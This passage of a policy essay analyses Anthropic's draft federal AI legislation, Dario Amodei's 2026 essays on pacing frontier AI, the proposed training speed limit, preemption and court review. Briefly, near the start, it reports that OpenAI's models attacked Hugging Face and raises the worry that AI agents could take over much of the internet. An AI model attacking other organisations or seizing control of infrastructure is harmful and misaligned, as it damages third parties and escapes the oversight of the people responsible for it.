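The draft also looked weak compared with what Amodei was writing in public. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that, since roughly that summer, AI had been helping to build its successors much faster, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face in July. That attack did little damage, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group of AI agents could take over much of the internet.

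He proposed three steps:

- companies would let outside evaluators, such as METR, work inside them with access like an employee's;
- companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult;
- democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Its drafters last edited the bill later that month, and Cimino said the ideas about pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether it could turn them into legislation. That is a fair excuse for leaving them out, but Amodei's own example shows a problem with the bill's existing text. The Commerce Department could not have gone to court over a danger six to twelve months away until that danger became imminent.

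Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), on 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. He outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. He presented several of Anthropic's voluntary actions as first steps towards such a law.

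One was an experimental speed limit. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. The law he proposed would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

Anthropic had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

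It is hard to tell how much the delay cost Anthropic. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors do not seem to have seen it as a serious loss. The safety benefit may also be small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group's *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) called the essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress and probably an agreement with China.

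The essay also changed Anthropic's position on state law. Amodei now wrote that a federal bill "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", and that states should be free to go further in most areas. The June framework had accepted a ceiling on state law for the functions covered by a strong federal law, and the October draft had offered a ceiling with a weaker federal law. Amodei was more consistent on liability. He wrote that complying with an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits, and the draft had also left ordinary state liability law in place.

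In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed with Amodei on both points. The words "primarily" and "most areas" still leave room for some preemption, so the change will be easier to judge once Anthropic publishes revised legislative text. The change came six weeks after the leak and less than a month after Democrats won control of Congress. The critics may have persuaded Amodei, or he may have seen that legislators no longer needed a broad override to pass a bill.

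### Amodei's reply to Calvin

In October, a few days after Cimino's reply, Amodei had already answered Nathan Calvin in a long post on X defending the company's record. He conceded that the leaked draft had been too broad on preemption, which suggests the critics had influenced him before the November elections changed Congress. He also said he had not read the draft.

If Amodei had not seen the draft, it is poor evidence of what he wanted. It is still evidence about Anthropic, because the company's federal affairs team showed it to legislators on the company's behalf, and they could not have known that the chief executive had not seen it. The admission is also hard to reconcile with his essays, in which he treats federal legislation as urgent. A congressional office that had adopted the draft in September could have introduced it as the position of the AI company best known for safety.

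Amodei defended the role of the courts, arguing that an agency that has to justify its decisions to a judge may end up stricter. This is plausible, because an agency that expects a challenge has to gather good evidence, and an order based on good evidence is harder for a company to overturn or a politician to dismiss.

In 1981, for example, the Reagan administration dropped a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Insurers sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had not justified dropping it. The government issued a new rule the following year.

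Asbestos is an example of the opposite. The Environmental Protection Agency spent ten years preparing a ban on most asbestos products, but in 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of it, largely because the agency had not shown that milder measures would not be enough. The agency hardly used its power to impose such bans again before Congress rewrote the law in 2016.

The difference is who could sue. In the car case, people who wanted a stricter rule took the government to court for being too lenient. Anthropic's draft would have had the Commerce Department petition a judge when it wanted to block a model, and American courts rarely review an agency's decision not to act against a company. A department reluctant to act could therefore have avoided court by never filing a petition. This was a realistic possibility because the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally signalled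 scepticism about AI safety concerns, according to Bullock.

Amodei's argument would be much stronger if the draft had let evaluators or state attorneys general ask the court to block a model when the department refused to. As written, the draft barred state courts from blocking a model and made the federal court decide every technical question afresh, which looks more like the asbestos case than the airbag case.

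### Attacks from the other side

Opponents of regulation disliked Amodei's proposals for nearly the opposite reasons. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative magazine National Review, Terry (2026) wrote that Amodei had "once again" asked the government to impose his own proposed rules on every frontier company while advertising that Anthropic already followed some of them. According to the article's summary, his ideas had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". That is too sweeping, since Mowshowitz supported the proposals and the AI Futures Project gave them a qualified welcome, but few people seem to have been fully satisfied.

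Terry's description recalls the older charge that a company may want its existing practices written into law so that only its competitors have to change. The speed limit does not fit that charge well, because the legal wait Amodei proposed is four to six times longer than the one Anthropic has adopted and would slow Anthropic too.

A speed limit could still help whichever company is ahead. If Anthropic had a two-month lead and every developer had to wait 90 days before using a new model for research, its rivals would find it harder to catch up through a sudden burst of automated progress. But Anthropic would also find it harder to extend its lead, and a leader whose models are already speeding up its research may value that more than protection from rivals. Embedded evaluators would more clearly disadvantage the company, because they would give outsiders a continuous view of its mistakes.
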